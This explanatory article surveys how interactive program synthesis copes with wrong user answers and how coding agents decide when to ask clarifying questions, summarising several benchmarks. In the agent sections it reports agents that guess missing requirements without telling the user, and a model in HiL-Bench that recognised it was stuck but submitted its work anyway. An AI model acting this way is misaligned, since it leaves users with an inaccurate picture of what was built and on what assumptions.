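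Ten more programmers thought aloud while they judged such conditions. When they decided that a condition was wrong, they had usually worked through an input on which it failed, most often to confirm a suspicion they already had. Programmers with no suspicion had less reason to look for such an input. A system could find the input itself and ask whether [1,1,2] and [1,4] should give [1] or [1,1], instead of asking whether the condition for shared elements is right. The question about specific lists should be much easier to answer, but none of these studies tried both questions on the same function.

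A small change to Fakhoury and colleagues' experiment would test whether people simply agree with a proposed output. They showed the input [1,2,4,6] to one group with the proposed output 0 and to another with no output. Showing it to a third group with the wrong output, 3, would reveal how many people accept a wrong proposal beyond the half who would have answered 3 anyway.

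## What happens when an answer is wrong?

If a system deletes every program that contradicts an answer, one wrong answer removes the target program for good. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The target then survives n answers with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.59 for five answers and 0.35 for ten. APEL's students were right 72% of the time, and at that accuracy the target would survive five answers with probability 0.19.

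Systems that delete candidate programs therefore depend on correct answers for their guarantees. *Synthesizing Queries via Interactive Sketching* (2019) describes a system that completes a partly written query by asking the user to approve each refinement. It is guaranteed to find the right query only if the user answers correctly every time.

### A mistake that leaves no trace

In the earlier example, 1,000 programs test whether x is greater than k. The user wants "x > 300", and the system asks about 500. The correct answer is true, but the user says false, which leaves only the programs with k from 500 to 999. The system next asks about 750, then 625, and so on, and the user correctly answers true each time. After eight or nine of these questions, the only program left is "x > 500", which is wrong for every number from 301 to 500.

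The answers never contradict each other. The system asks a true-or-false question only when its candidates disagree, so at least one program fits whichever answer the user gives. An output question can reveal a mistake if the user's output matches no candidate, but it often matches one. To catch the remaining mistakes, the system has to use some of its questions on inputs where its candidates all give the same answer. In this example, asking about 400 at the end would expose the problem, because "x > 500" returns false and the user would say true.

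The mistake can also outlast the session, because a wrong test that a TiCoder user approves stays with the code and will later fail on correct versions and pass on the faulty one.

### Lowering a probability instead of deleting

A more forgiving system keeps every candidate and lowers the probability of those that contradict the answer. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a program s after the user gives the answer r is

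P(s | r) = P(s) · P(r | s) / Σ P(s′) · P(r | s′)

Here P(r | s) is the chance that the user would answer r if s were the target, and the sum is over all candidates. Strict deletion is the special case in which this chance is 1 for programs that return r and 0 for the rest.

Zhong and colleagues used this rule in APEL. While choosing questions, they assumed that a student knows the answer 70% of the time and otherwise picks an option at random. With two possible outputs, half of those guesses are right, so the student gives the correct output with probability 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. If two programs start out equally likely, one answer raises the program it supports to

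(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.85

A second answer in favour of the same program raises that program's probability to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.97. If the second answer supports the other program, both probabilities return to 0.5, and the system can ask again. APEL stopped early once a program's probability passed 0.9, so it would need two agreeing answers here.

After the study, Zhong and colleagues replaced the fixed 70% with estimates for each student and each subject area. They based the estimates on how often a student agreed with the other students and with Codex, so they didn't need the correct answers.

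They also tried strict deletion, using the answers of one randomly chosen student per question. On the easy questions, 75% of the resulting queries were correct, which is worse than the 78% Codex got without asking anyone. The full method did better than both, but it also used more people's answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from reweighting.

### When people repeat the same mistake

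The increase from 0.85 to 0.97 is valid only if errors in the two answers are independent. If someone has misread the description, they will probably give the same wrong answer again, so the second answer should not count as further evidence.

Some of Fakhoury and colleagues' participants counted from 1 instead of 0 in the task of finding the smallest missing number. Suppose one of them answers five questions that separate the two readings. A system that assumes each answer has an independent 15% chance of being wrong would then give the wrong program a probability above 99.9%. Stopping after one question would have been better, because the system would still have been unsure. Asking more people helps only if they don't share the misreading, and Pastore and colleagues found cases where a majority of 20 workers shared one.

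Sometimes the question itself causes the error. Sorting people by age should give the reverse of sorting them by date of birth, but APEL found databases where it didn't, because the ages and dates of birth didn't match. Zhong and colleagues report that such databases confuse people. Asking a second student the same question may not help, because the data would still be impossible.

*Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data with Guarantees* (Handa, 2021) shows that the chance of recovering the right program from corrupted examples depends on how well the system's penalty for a mismatch fits the process that corrupted them. It also gives conditions under which more examples make success more likely. A penalty designed for occasional slips doesn't fit a user who misunderstands every example of one kind.

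The same problem arises when a language model writes the tests. *ExeCRE* (2026) describes B4, a method that treats both the model's programs and its tests as unreliable and uses Bayesian reasoning to weigh them against each other. B4 helps less when the programs and tests are based on the same misreading of the request.

### What random errors cost in questions

Even when errors are independent, they make each answer less informative. A yes-or-no question that splits the candidates evenly gives 1 bit if the user is always right. If the user is wrong with probability p, part of the uncertainty about the answer comes from the user's slips and reveals nothing about the program. Subtracting that part leaves

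I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.1 this is 0.53 bits, so the system needs nearly twice as many questions. The last column divides log₂ 1,000 by I(p), to show roughly what this means for the 1,000 "greater than" programs:

| Chance of a wrong answer | Bits per answer | Questions for 1,000 programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 14 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 36 |
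| 30% | 0.12 | 84 |

At 50%, the answers carry no information and no number of questions is enough.

Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, show that a search can come close to these figures. Their methods keep a weight for every candidate. After each answer, they scale the weights according to how likely the answer would be if that candidate were the target, then choose a question that divides the total weight about evenly. Being more certain of the result takes extra questions. In a version of the search where the answer can also be "that's the one", the average is at most

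(H + log₂(1/δ) + 1) / I(p)

H is the entropy of the prior and δ is the accepted chance of returning the wrong candidate. With 1,000 equally likely candidates, 10% of answers wrong and δ = 5%, this comes to about 29 questions. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that, for large n, any method needs at least about (1 − δ) log₂ n / I(p) questions, so no other method can save many.

A simpler approach is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. If 10% of answers are wrong, asking each of the ten questions up to seven times makes all ten majorities correct about 97% of the time, compared with 92% for five times. With a limit of seven, the system can move on once four answers agree, so the whole search takes between 40 and 70 questions. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) analyses this approach and finds that the number of repeats has to grow with the logarithm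 of the number of questions. Keeping weights takes fewer questions because later questions also help to check earlier answers.

Both approaches assume that errors are independent. Dereniowski and colleagues' method for ordinary binary search even asks the same question several times in a row. This works for a measuring device with random noise, but a person who has just typed an answer is likely to type it again.

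### Allowing for one lie

Another theory assumes a limit on the number of wrong answers, without assuming that they are random. The mathematician Stanisław Ulam asked how many yes-or-no questions it takes to find a number between 1 and 1,000,000 if the person answering may lie once. Without lies, 20 questions are enough. Pelc proved in 1987 that the minimum is 25 with one possible lie. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short proof.

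Their strategy starts with the usual 20 questions, one for each binary digit of the number. One number then fits all the answers, and 20 others fit all but one. Five more questions are enough to find the right number among these 21, even if one of those five answers is the lie.

For an even number n of candidates, the minimum is the smallest q that satisfies

n ≤ 2^q / (q + 1)

The q + 1 is the number of answer sequences each candidate could produce, one with no lie and one for each place where the lie could fall. For 1,000 programs, q is 14, only four more than without lies. Asking every question twice, and a third time where the answers differ, would take up to 21 questions.

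The game allows any yes-or-no question, including "Is the third binary digit of the number a 1?" A system that can only ask about a program's output on some input may need more questions. The guarantee also holds only up to the agreed number of lies, and a user who misreads a description can easily exceed that number.

### How one wrong label affected automatic repair

*Human-In-The-Loop Automatic Program Repair* (Böhme, Geethal and Pham, 2019) describes Learn2Fix, a tool for users who report a bug with a single input that triggers it. In the paper's example, a program should recognise equilateral triangles but calls one with sides 2, 2 and 2 isosceles. Learn2Fix changes the numbers slightly and asks the user pass/fail questions about the results, such as whether "isosceles" is wrong for 3, 3 and 3. It uses the answers to learn a rule that predicts which inputs trigger the bug, and uses that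 rule to choose further questions. A separate repair tool then changes the program until it passes the tests the user has labelled.

The original version assumed that every answer was correct. In a longer article with the same title, Geethal, Böhme and Pham dropped this assumption and tested 552 faulty programs with a simulated user who answered at most 20 questions. With 5% of the answers wrong, the median share of programs that the repair tool GenProg could fix fell from 16% to 1%.

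GenProg is so sensitive because of how it looks for the faulty line. It gives a line a suspicion score of 1 if only failing tests run it, but 0.1 if even one passing test does. A single failing test that the user marks as passing can therefore lower the faulty line's score from 1 to 0.1. Another repair tool, Angelix, uses a score that changes gradually with the number of failing tests, and its repair rate fell less.

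Wrong labels also made later questions worse. Learn2Fix makes new inputs by changing ones the user labelled as failures. If one of those was really a pass, its variants seldom trigger the bug. For most programs, when 20% of labels were wrong, Learn2Fix asked about fewer than half of the bug-triggering inputs it had generated. Early mistakes did the most harm because the rule was based on only a few labels at that point.

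Geethal and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which six people answered questions about the triangle program, taking 2 to 40 seconds on each. Five made no mistakes, and one marked two correct results as failures. Triangles are familiar and the participants said the questions were easy, so people checking less familiar programs would probably make more errors.

### Finding the suspicious answers

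If most answers are right, a wrong one may stand out. IsoNoise, which Kapugama (2025) presents in *Isolating Noisy Labelled Test Cases in Human-in-the-Loop Oracle Learning*, looks for such labels after a Learn2Fix session:

1. It leaves out one labelled test and learns the rule again from the others, plus a slightly altered copy of that test labelled by the original rule.
2. It checks whether the new rule disagrees with the user's label, and repeats this 20 times with different copies. More than 15 disagreements make the test a suspect.
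3. It learns another rule from the tests that aren't suspects. It asks the user again about each suspect that this rule predicts will fail or would label differently.
4. If the user changes a label, it starts over with the corrected set.

Kapugama tested IsoNoise on 552 programs with at most 20 labels each, after flipping 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels. For most programs, it found over 67% of the wrong labels. It was better at finding failures marked as passes than passes marked as failures. The typical number of repeated questions was only slightly higher than the number of wrong labels.

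The experiment assumed that the user answered every repeated question correctly. Kapugama expects people to look more closely the second time, and suggests asking a colleague instead, but tested neither idea. The study also didn't measure whether the corrected labels led to better repairs. Since one wrong label in 20 stopped most of GenProg's repairs, the third of wrong labels that IsoNoise can miss may still prevent repairs.

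A system can also look for a simple program that fits all but one of the answers. In an example from *Perfect is the Enemy of Good* (Peleg and Polikarpova, 2020), a programmer wants to count the line breaks in a text and gives four examples. A typing error in the last one leaves the text with two line breaks, although the expected count is 3. An ordinary synthesiser returned a long, complicated set of conditions that satisfied all four examples. The paper's tool, Bester, gave the top rank to a much simpler program that fit three. It also displayed the program's result for the fourth, 2, next to the expected 3, which gives the programmer a reason to reread that example.

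On every benchmark task that contained an error, Bester ranked the correct program in its top three. But the user study gave programmers tasks too hard for the tool to solve, rather than tasks with faulty examples, so it doesn't show whether people notice their own mistakes this way.

### Letting people say "not sure" or change their minds

A "not sure" option can prevent some wrong answers. If a user knows the answer 70% of the time and otherwise guesses between two outputs, each answer to an evenly split question gives an average of 0.39 bits of information. If the user says "not sure" instead of guessing, the average rises to 0.7 bits per question, because every definite answer is then correct. The system can also safely delete the programs that contradict a definite answer.

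This option works only for users who realise that they don't know the answer. The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so many of them might not have used it. APEL's "No answer is correct" and TiCoder's "undefined" are instead for reporting a problem with the question. The instructions for students using APEL were to make their best guess when a question was ambiguous and explain the problem in a comment, but the system didn't use the comments when it updated the probabilities. Zhong and colleagues suggest asking for confidence ratings in future, but haven't tried them with people.

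The system can also show what an answer implies before acting on it. If a user types [1,1] as the shared elements of [1,1,2] and [1,1,3], it might show that [5,5,5] and [5,5,5] would then give [5,5,5]. A user who wanted a set, without duplicates, could then notice the mistake. FlashProg's previews were similar, but its user study didn't measure whether they prevented wrong choices.

To let users correct a mistake they notice later, the system needs to keep their answers as well as the programs that fit them. Chu and colleagues recommend storing users' answers with the tests. The system can then withdraw one answer and recompute the candidates from the others. In the "x > 300" example, withdrawing the wrong answer about 500 brings back every program with k from 0 to 500. Once the user has corrected that answer, finding the target can still take nine more questions, almost as many as starting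 again. The user also has to work out which answer to withdraw, and the studies of TiCoder, APEL and Learn2Fix didn't test whether people can do that.

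## Do coding agents know when to ask?

Coding agents usually ask too few questions. When a request lacks a necessary detail, most of them guess it and start work, even though many can ask a useful question when told to. Unlike the systems in earlier sections, agents work inside a whole project and can often find the missing detail by reading files or running code. To ask well, an agent must therefore notice that something is missing, judge whether it matters and whether the project already supplies it, and ask a question that recovers it.

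### One issue with a detail removed

A bug report for Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, is about the method `Header.fromstring`, which fails when given bytes instead of text. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a vaguer version that describes only a method that fails on byte input in Python 3 and a counterpart that handles both text and binary modes.

The agent has to notice that the report doesn't name the method, then decide whether to ask. The name matters because changing the wrong method leaves the bug in place. But the agent might find the right one without asking, by looking for pairs of methods that fit the description and passing bytes to each one. It is less likely to learn from the code what the user wants to happen when the bytes aren't valid text.

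Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both asked which method was failing and asked for a byte string that caused the failure. The simulated user, a language model that had the full report, named the method but couldn't give an example byte string. On another issue, Llama 3.1 70B asked whether there were any known workarounds, and the simulated user didn't know.

### Do agents notice that something is missing?

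Vijayvargiya and colleagues started from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues that human reviewers had judged complete enough to solve. GPT-4o summarised each one, leaving out the details needed for a solution. The researchers gave agents either the full issue or the summary and recorded whether the agents asked anything in the first three turns. They told agents in a neutral prompt to ask if anything was unclear, and in a strong prompt that their success depended on having all the details.

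| Model | Neutral prompt: didn't ask about a summary | Neutral prompt: asked about a full issue | Strong prompt: didn't ask about a summary | Strong prompt: asked about a full issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
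| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did better than its predecessor, but models that were good at programming didn't always notice gaps. Qwen 3 Coder solves about as many full issues as Claude Sonnet 4, yet it never asked a question under any prompt. Llama asked far more often under the strong prompt, but it asked about full issues as often as about summaries.

The task should have been easy, because the summaries left out the code snippets and error messages that even vague issues from real users often contain. A request that lacks only one detail looks much more complete than these summaries.

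Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifyCodeBench*, tested such requests in July 2026. Two doctoral students deleted one to three details from each of 419 competition problems and wrote down the question that would recover each detail. At every turn, the model had to either ask one question or return its code. Recovering all the details took an average of 1.6 questions per problem. The score in this table rises when a model asks the needed questions early, up to a maximum of 1:

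| Model | Questions asked per problem | Score for asking the needed questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.07 |

GPT-5 asked less than the older GPT-4o and chose its questions no better. Gemini asked more questions than necessary, but many of them were not about the missing details. When a problem lacked two details, the best model asked about both only 8% of the time.

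Models without extended reasoning rarely asked about comparison rules, such as how to break a tie. The best of them asked about these rules in 12.5% of cases, whereas three of the five models always asked about missing numerical precision. Some of these categories probably contain only a few cases, so the exact percentages mean little. But an agent that doesn't ask about ties will choose a rule without telling the user.

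A model is sometimes right not to ask a question that the benchmark expects. In one problem, a stack starts with 100 cards, and the program handles at most 100 instructions, each adding or removing one card. The students deleted a sentence saying that the stack always has a card to remove, but the limits already guarantee this, so a model has no reason to ask. The model in Fang and colleagues' example failed because it started with an empty stack, although the request still specified 100 cards.

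### Which gaps need a question?

Coding agents can often infer missing requirements from the project. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 real conversations between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction omitted something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project.

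In their example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's logs show that most timed-out payments did go through and only the confirmation was lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. Asking the user wouldn't help, because the user doesn't know this either.

Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Eight leading models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often with the user's partial instruction than with a full specification. Some agents never opened the record that held the answer. Others fixed the fault the user reported but missed the general rule behind it.

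In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, which Scale AI released in April 2026, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which only a person has the answer. Human annotators took 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks and added three to five *blockers* to each. A blocker is a missing value, an ambiguous request or a contradiction that the agent can't resolve by searching or guessing. A database task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents could question a simulated person, who answered only questions about a blocker.

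Agents could not see most of these gaps until they started work. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the task description for the database tasks, it asked questions about 11% of the blockers. When it could also inspect the database and run queries, that share rose to 61%.

Trinh and colleagues measured *recall*, the share of blockers that the agent asked about successfully, and *precision*, the share of its questions that concerned a blocker. They combined the two into one score:

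Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so it scores 14.5%. The models did as follows:

| Model | Database tasks: recall | Database tasks: precision | Coding tasks: recall | Coding tasks: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
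| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

On the coding tasks, every model missed more than 60% of the blockers. GPT-5.4 found slightly more than GPT-5.3-Codex, but both asked too few questions. Gemini asked many irrelevant questions about databases, and Claude asked many about code. When they failed, the GPT models tended to act on a wrong belief without noticing any uncertainty, while Claude often recognised that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

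Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks when it had full information and 39.3% when it had to ask. This drop looks larger than you would expect from the recall figures because a solution had to resolve every blocker. If Claude had a 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, it would find all four about 14% of the time. With the three attempts the benchmark allowed, it would succeed at least once about 36% of the time, close to the actual 39.3%.

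### Do the questions recover the missing detail?

Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, gave eleven agents requests that always lacked something and encouraged them to ask. The benchmark, from March 2026, therefore tests the quality of their questions more than their decision to ask. It uses 750 programming problems, each in three versions. GPT-4o removed the goal in one version and a technical condition in another, and replaced a precise term with a vague one in the third. A scripted user answered the questions. This table shows how many of the missing conditions some of the agents recovered, and how many turns that took:

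| Agent | Missing conditions recovered | Average turn on which it recovered them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 95.1% | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.0% | 1.9 |
| CodeX-GPT5 | 74.8% | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.3% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 64.0% | 1.6 |
| Aider-GPT5 | 39.6% | 1.6 |

GPT5-Coder tended to put several questions in one message, for example about the sort order and the data type. Qwen2.5-Coder often asked about the data type first, and asked about the sort order only after getting a reply. The newer Qwen3-Coder recovered the same share of conditions in fewer turns. Aider, an open-source coding tool, recovered far fewer conditions with GPT-5 than the other two GPT-5 agents did, so the software around a model may matter as much as the model. Aider's low average turn count is misleading because it excludes the conditions Aider never recovered.

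When the prompt in Ambig-SWE required models to ask questions, Qwen 3 Coder asked an average of 6.0 per issue and Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.0. By one measure, which compares the meaning of the text before and after the answers, the two models gained almost the same amount of information. The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and asked about what they couldn't find there. Qwen and DeepSeek asked straight away, sometimes about details they could have found in the code. DeepSeek also asked about internal details that a person reporting a bug is unlikely to know.

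Most of these benchmarks can't show whether agents would ask users needless questions when the request is already complete. Of the four main ones, only Ambig-SWE mixed complete and incomplete requests.

### Training a model to ask

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to write questions for a separate coding agent. They first removed different kinds of information from GitHub issues and measured how the agent's success changed across 700 altered issues. Error messages and descriptions of the failure appeared to matter most, followed by details of how to implement the fix. The confidence intervals overlapped, so this ranking is uncertain.

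They then trained CLARITI, based on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B. It first learned from 3,000 examples of incomplete issues with suitable questions. In a second stage, it wrote sets of questions for 1,000 other issues and received a reward for each set:

reward = ¼ × (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance)

- *Non-redundancy* is the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer.
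- *Diversity* falls if questions repeat one another or would fit almost any issue.
- *Answerability* is the share of questions whose answers appear in the full issue, which stands in for what the user knows.
- *Relevance* is higher for the kinds of information that had helped the agent most.

A language model scored each set of questions on these properties in order. If a set did too poorly on one, scoring stopped and the set got no credit. Without this rule, the model asking the questions could have got a high answerability score by asking for information already in the issue.

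The researchers tested CLARITI on 250 incomplete issues. The same coding agent solved the issues each time, after a single round of questions to a simulated user:

| Source of questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI after the first training stage only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
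| CLARITI trained without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI trained without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| None, but with the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5, or about two fewer per issue. It solved only three more of the 250 issues, so the two are best considered equal on that measure. Errors and failures were the subject of 26% of CLARITI's questions, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. Without the answerability reward, CLARITI's questions were almost useless to the agent, possibly because unanswerable questions filled the agent's context with text it couldn't use.

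CLARITI still has plenty of room to improve. Only about 37% of its questions had an answer in the full issue, almost the same share as for GPT-5. It also wrote its questions before the agent had looked at the code, so it couldn't leave out questions that searching the code would answer.

Trinh and colleagues instead trained an agent that could ask at any point in its work. They gave Qwen3 32B a reward of 0.3 for each question about a blocker and subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, they added the share of blockers the agent had found to the reward. Both recall and precision improved on new tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions about code, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned more than the habits of one kind of task.

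### When is the best time to ask?

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer changes as the agent works. They removed one piece of information from each of 84 tasks and supplied it after the agent had used 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions it normally needed. The agents couldn't ask questions themselves, so only the timing varied. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded:

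| Task and missing information | Never supplied | 10% | 50% | 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: the goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Tool use: which data to use | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Code repair: the goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Code repair: which data to use | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Code repair: a rule to follow | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

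The tool-use tasks were short, and a wrong start used up most of the available actions, so learning the goal halfway through was barely better than never learning it. Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. Their results for code repair contradict this, since even an answer 90% of the way through beat none for all three kinds of information in the table. These rows are based on only 21 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences between columns are unreliable.

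An agent can also ask too soon. Claude Opus 4.6 identified few of HiL-Bench's blockers before examining the database. Reading the relevant code doesn't commit the agent to anything, so a sensible time to ask is after reading it but before changing it.

Agents that chose when to ask tended to ask later than this. Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions of simulated office work, all with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but 52% isn't clearly too often, since the instructions were always incomplete.

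Agents also do extra work when they get information late. Pipeline Mag's *Requirements After the First Edit Cost Coding Agents Double* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises a study of 3,553 coding sessions. When a requirement arrived after agents had started writing, they deleted about twice as much code as they did for other edits. Warning them that a change was coming made no measurable difference. The finished code passed about as many tests either way, so the main harm was extra time and computation.

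### When is a question worth the interruption?

A simple rule captures the trade-off. The agent should ask if

p × R > C

A coding agent should ask when pR > C, where p is the probability that its guess is wrong, R is the rework time that asking now would avoid, and C is the user's time taken up by the interruption. If a question takes two minutes of the user's time and a wrong guess would mean 20 minutes of rework, asking is worthwhile when the guess has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. At 30%, the expected rework is six minutes, so the agent should ask. At 5%, it is one minute, so the agent should go ahead and mention its assumption.

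Under this rule, timing also matters. Suppose the agent is halfway through and its guess has a 30% chance of being wrong. Half of the work may already be wasted, so an answer now can prevent only ten minutes of rework, or three on average, which still justifies the interruption. With 10% of the work left, the expected saving is about half a minute, too little to justify asking. This assumes the user would notice the mistake at the end. If the shop's owner would discover a faulty payment system only after customers had been charged twice, R is far larger, and even a late question is worthwhile.

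Users can't answer every question. If only 37% of questions get a useful answer, as with CLARITI's, asking at the start saves an expected 2.2 minutes instead of six, barely more than the time lost to the interruption. Putting several questions in one message helps because it interrupts the user only once. Searching the project first helps even more if it takes the agent a minute and the user no time.

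The hardest quantity to estimate is p. The agent could compare several solutions, much as Mu and colleagues did in ClarifyGPT, but that takes far more computation for a change to a large project and still misses a wrong assumption that all the solutions share. GPT-5.4 often failed in this way on HiL-Bench. It had a wrong belief and no sign of doubt, so by its own estimate there was nothing to ask.

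### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic has published data from about 500,000 interactive sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, according to figure captions that MarketNews reproduced. The software company Cosmic reports that Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals, while people interrupted it in 7.1%. Both rates were lower on simpler goals.

Many of these stops had little to do with a vague request. Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents* lists the most common reasons Anthropic found. Claude offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops, gathered diagnostic information in 21%, and clarified a vague request in 13%. People supplied missing technical context in 32% of their interruptions. If the same shares apply to the most complex goals, Claude asked about a vague request in roughly 2% of turns, and people supplied missing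 context in roughly another 2%.

Some of those interruptions may mark places where Claude should have asked, but others may concern details the user thought of only after seeing the work. The figures also leave out every wrong guess the user didn't notice. Unnoticed wrong guesses may become more common as people review less. CFA UK quotes Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code act without approval for each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%.

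## How much does the software improve when the agent asks first?

Asking first can greatly raise an agent's success rate when a request for new software leaves out most of the details. In an October 2026 experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, completed 6% of such tasks without asking anything and 49% after questioning a simulated client. With the complete requirements from the start, it completed 75%. No study has yet measured the gain this way with real clients, who may not have decided what they want.

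### Questions first, then two separate tests

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tasks from software jobs on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Each job had paid at least $4,000. GPT-6 Astra, a stronger OpenAI model, read the messages between client and freelancer and listed the requirements that mattered for delivery. Two reviewers with industry experience then checked that the requirements, questions and tests agreed. Each task runs as follows:

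1. The agent receives an incomplete request and a workspace with files, data and some starter code. It can read these and ask the client as many questions as it likes, but it can't start programming.
2. GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client and knows all the requirements. A second copy of Luna checks every reply and can send it back for correction.
3. When the agent decides it has asked enough, the researchers start two separate runs from the same conversation.
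4. In the first run, the agent writes the software without further help. It passes the task only if the software passes every test.
5. In the second run, the agent answers three to seven questions about what the client wants. A third copy of Luna compares the answers with reference answers and gives half credit for incomplete ones.

For a booking system, one of these questions might be "Which cancellations qualify for a refund?" The agent must not see the question before it writes the program, because it would learn from the question that some cancellations don't qualify.

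| Model | Tasks passed | Score for understanding the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

With 100 tasks per model, gaps of a few points may be due to chance. Astra may also have had an advantage because it helped write the tasks and tests.

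### Which failures come from missing information?

Li and colleagues ran two of the cheaper models under three conditions:

| Model and condition | Tasks passed | Individual requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no questions | 6% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, questions | 49% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, complete requirements | 75% | 93.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, no questions | 5% | 36.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, questions | 39% | 77.8% |
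| GLM-5.3 Flash, complete requirements | 71% | 91.1% |

Luna failed 25 of the 100 tasks even with complete requirements, so those failures came from building the software. It passed 26 fewer tasks (95% confidence interval 14 to 37) when it had to ask for the requirements, which roughly measures what it failed to learn by asking. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the corresponding numbers are 29 and 32.

Luna passed more tasks when it was given complete requirements than Astra, a much stronger model, passed by asking questions. Astra cost about 50 times as much per task in the main comparison.

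As in HiL-Bench, missing one requirement fails the whole task, and each task here has about five requirements. Giving Luna the complete requirements raised the share of individual requirements it met by only about 10 percentage points, but it raised the share of tasks it passed by 26 points.

The 6% probably understates how useful software written without questions would be to a client. The missing details include how to start the program and how to format its inputs and outputs. A program with a wrong field name fails the tests, though a client could have it fixed in minutes. The gain from asking is also smaller when the agent works on an existing project, because it can find many of the answers in the code. In the CLARITI experiment on GitHub issues, asking raised the success rate by about 14 percentage points.

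Li and colleagues set no limit on questions, so the agents could have asked more. When the agents stopped, the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the initially hidden requirements, depending on the model. The agents could sometimes work out the rest from a partial answer or the files, which is why they met far more requirements than you would expect from these figures.

### Knowing a requirement but not building it

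An agent can receive a complete answer and still get the requirement wrong. Across the nine models, the agents gave incorrect answers for 2.8% to 6.4% of the hidden requirements that the client had fully disclosed, and incomplete answers for another 2.4% to 14.9%. Some of these may be grading errors, but the researchers agreed with the grader on the answers they checked.

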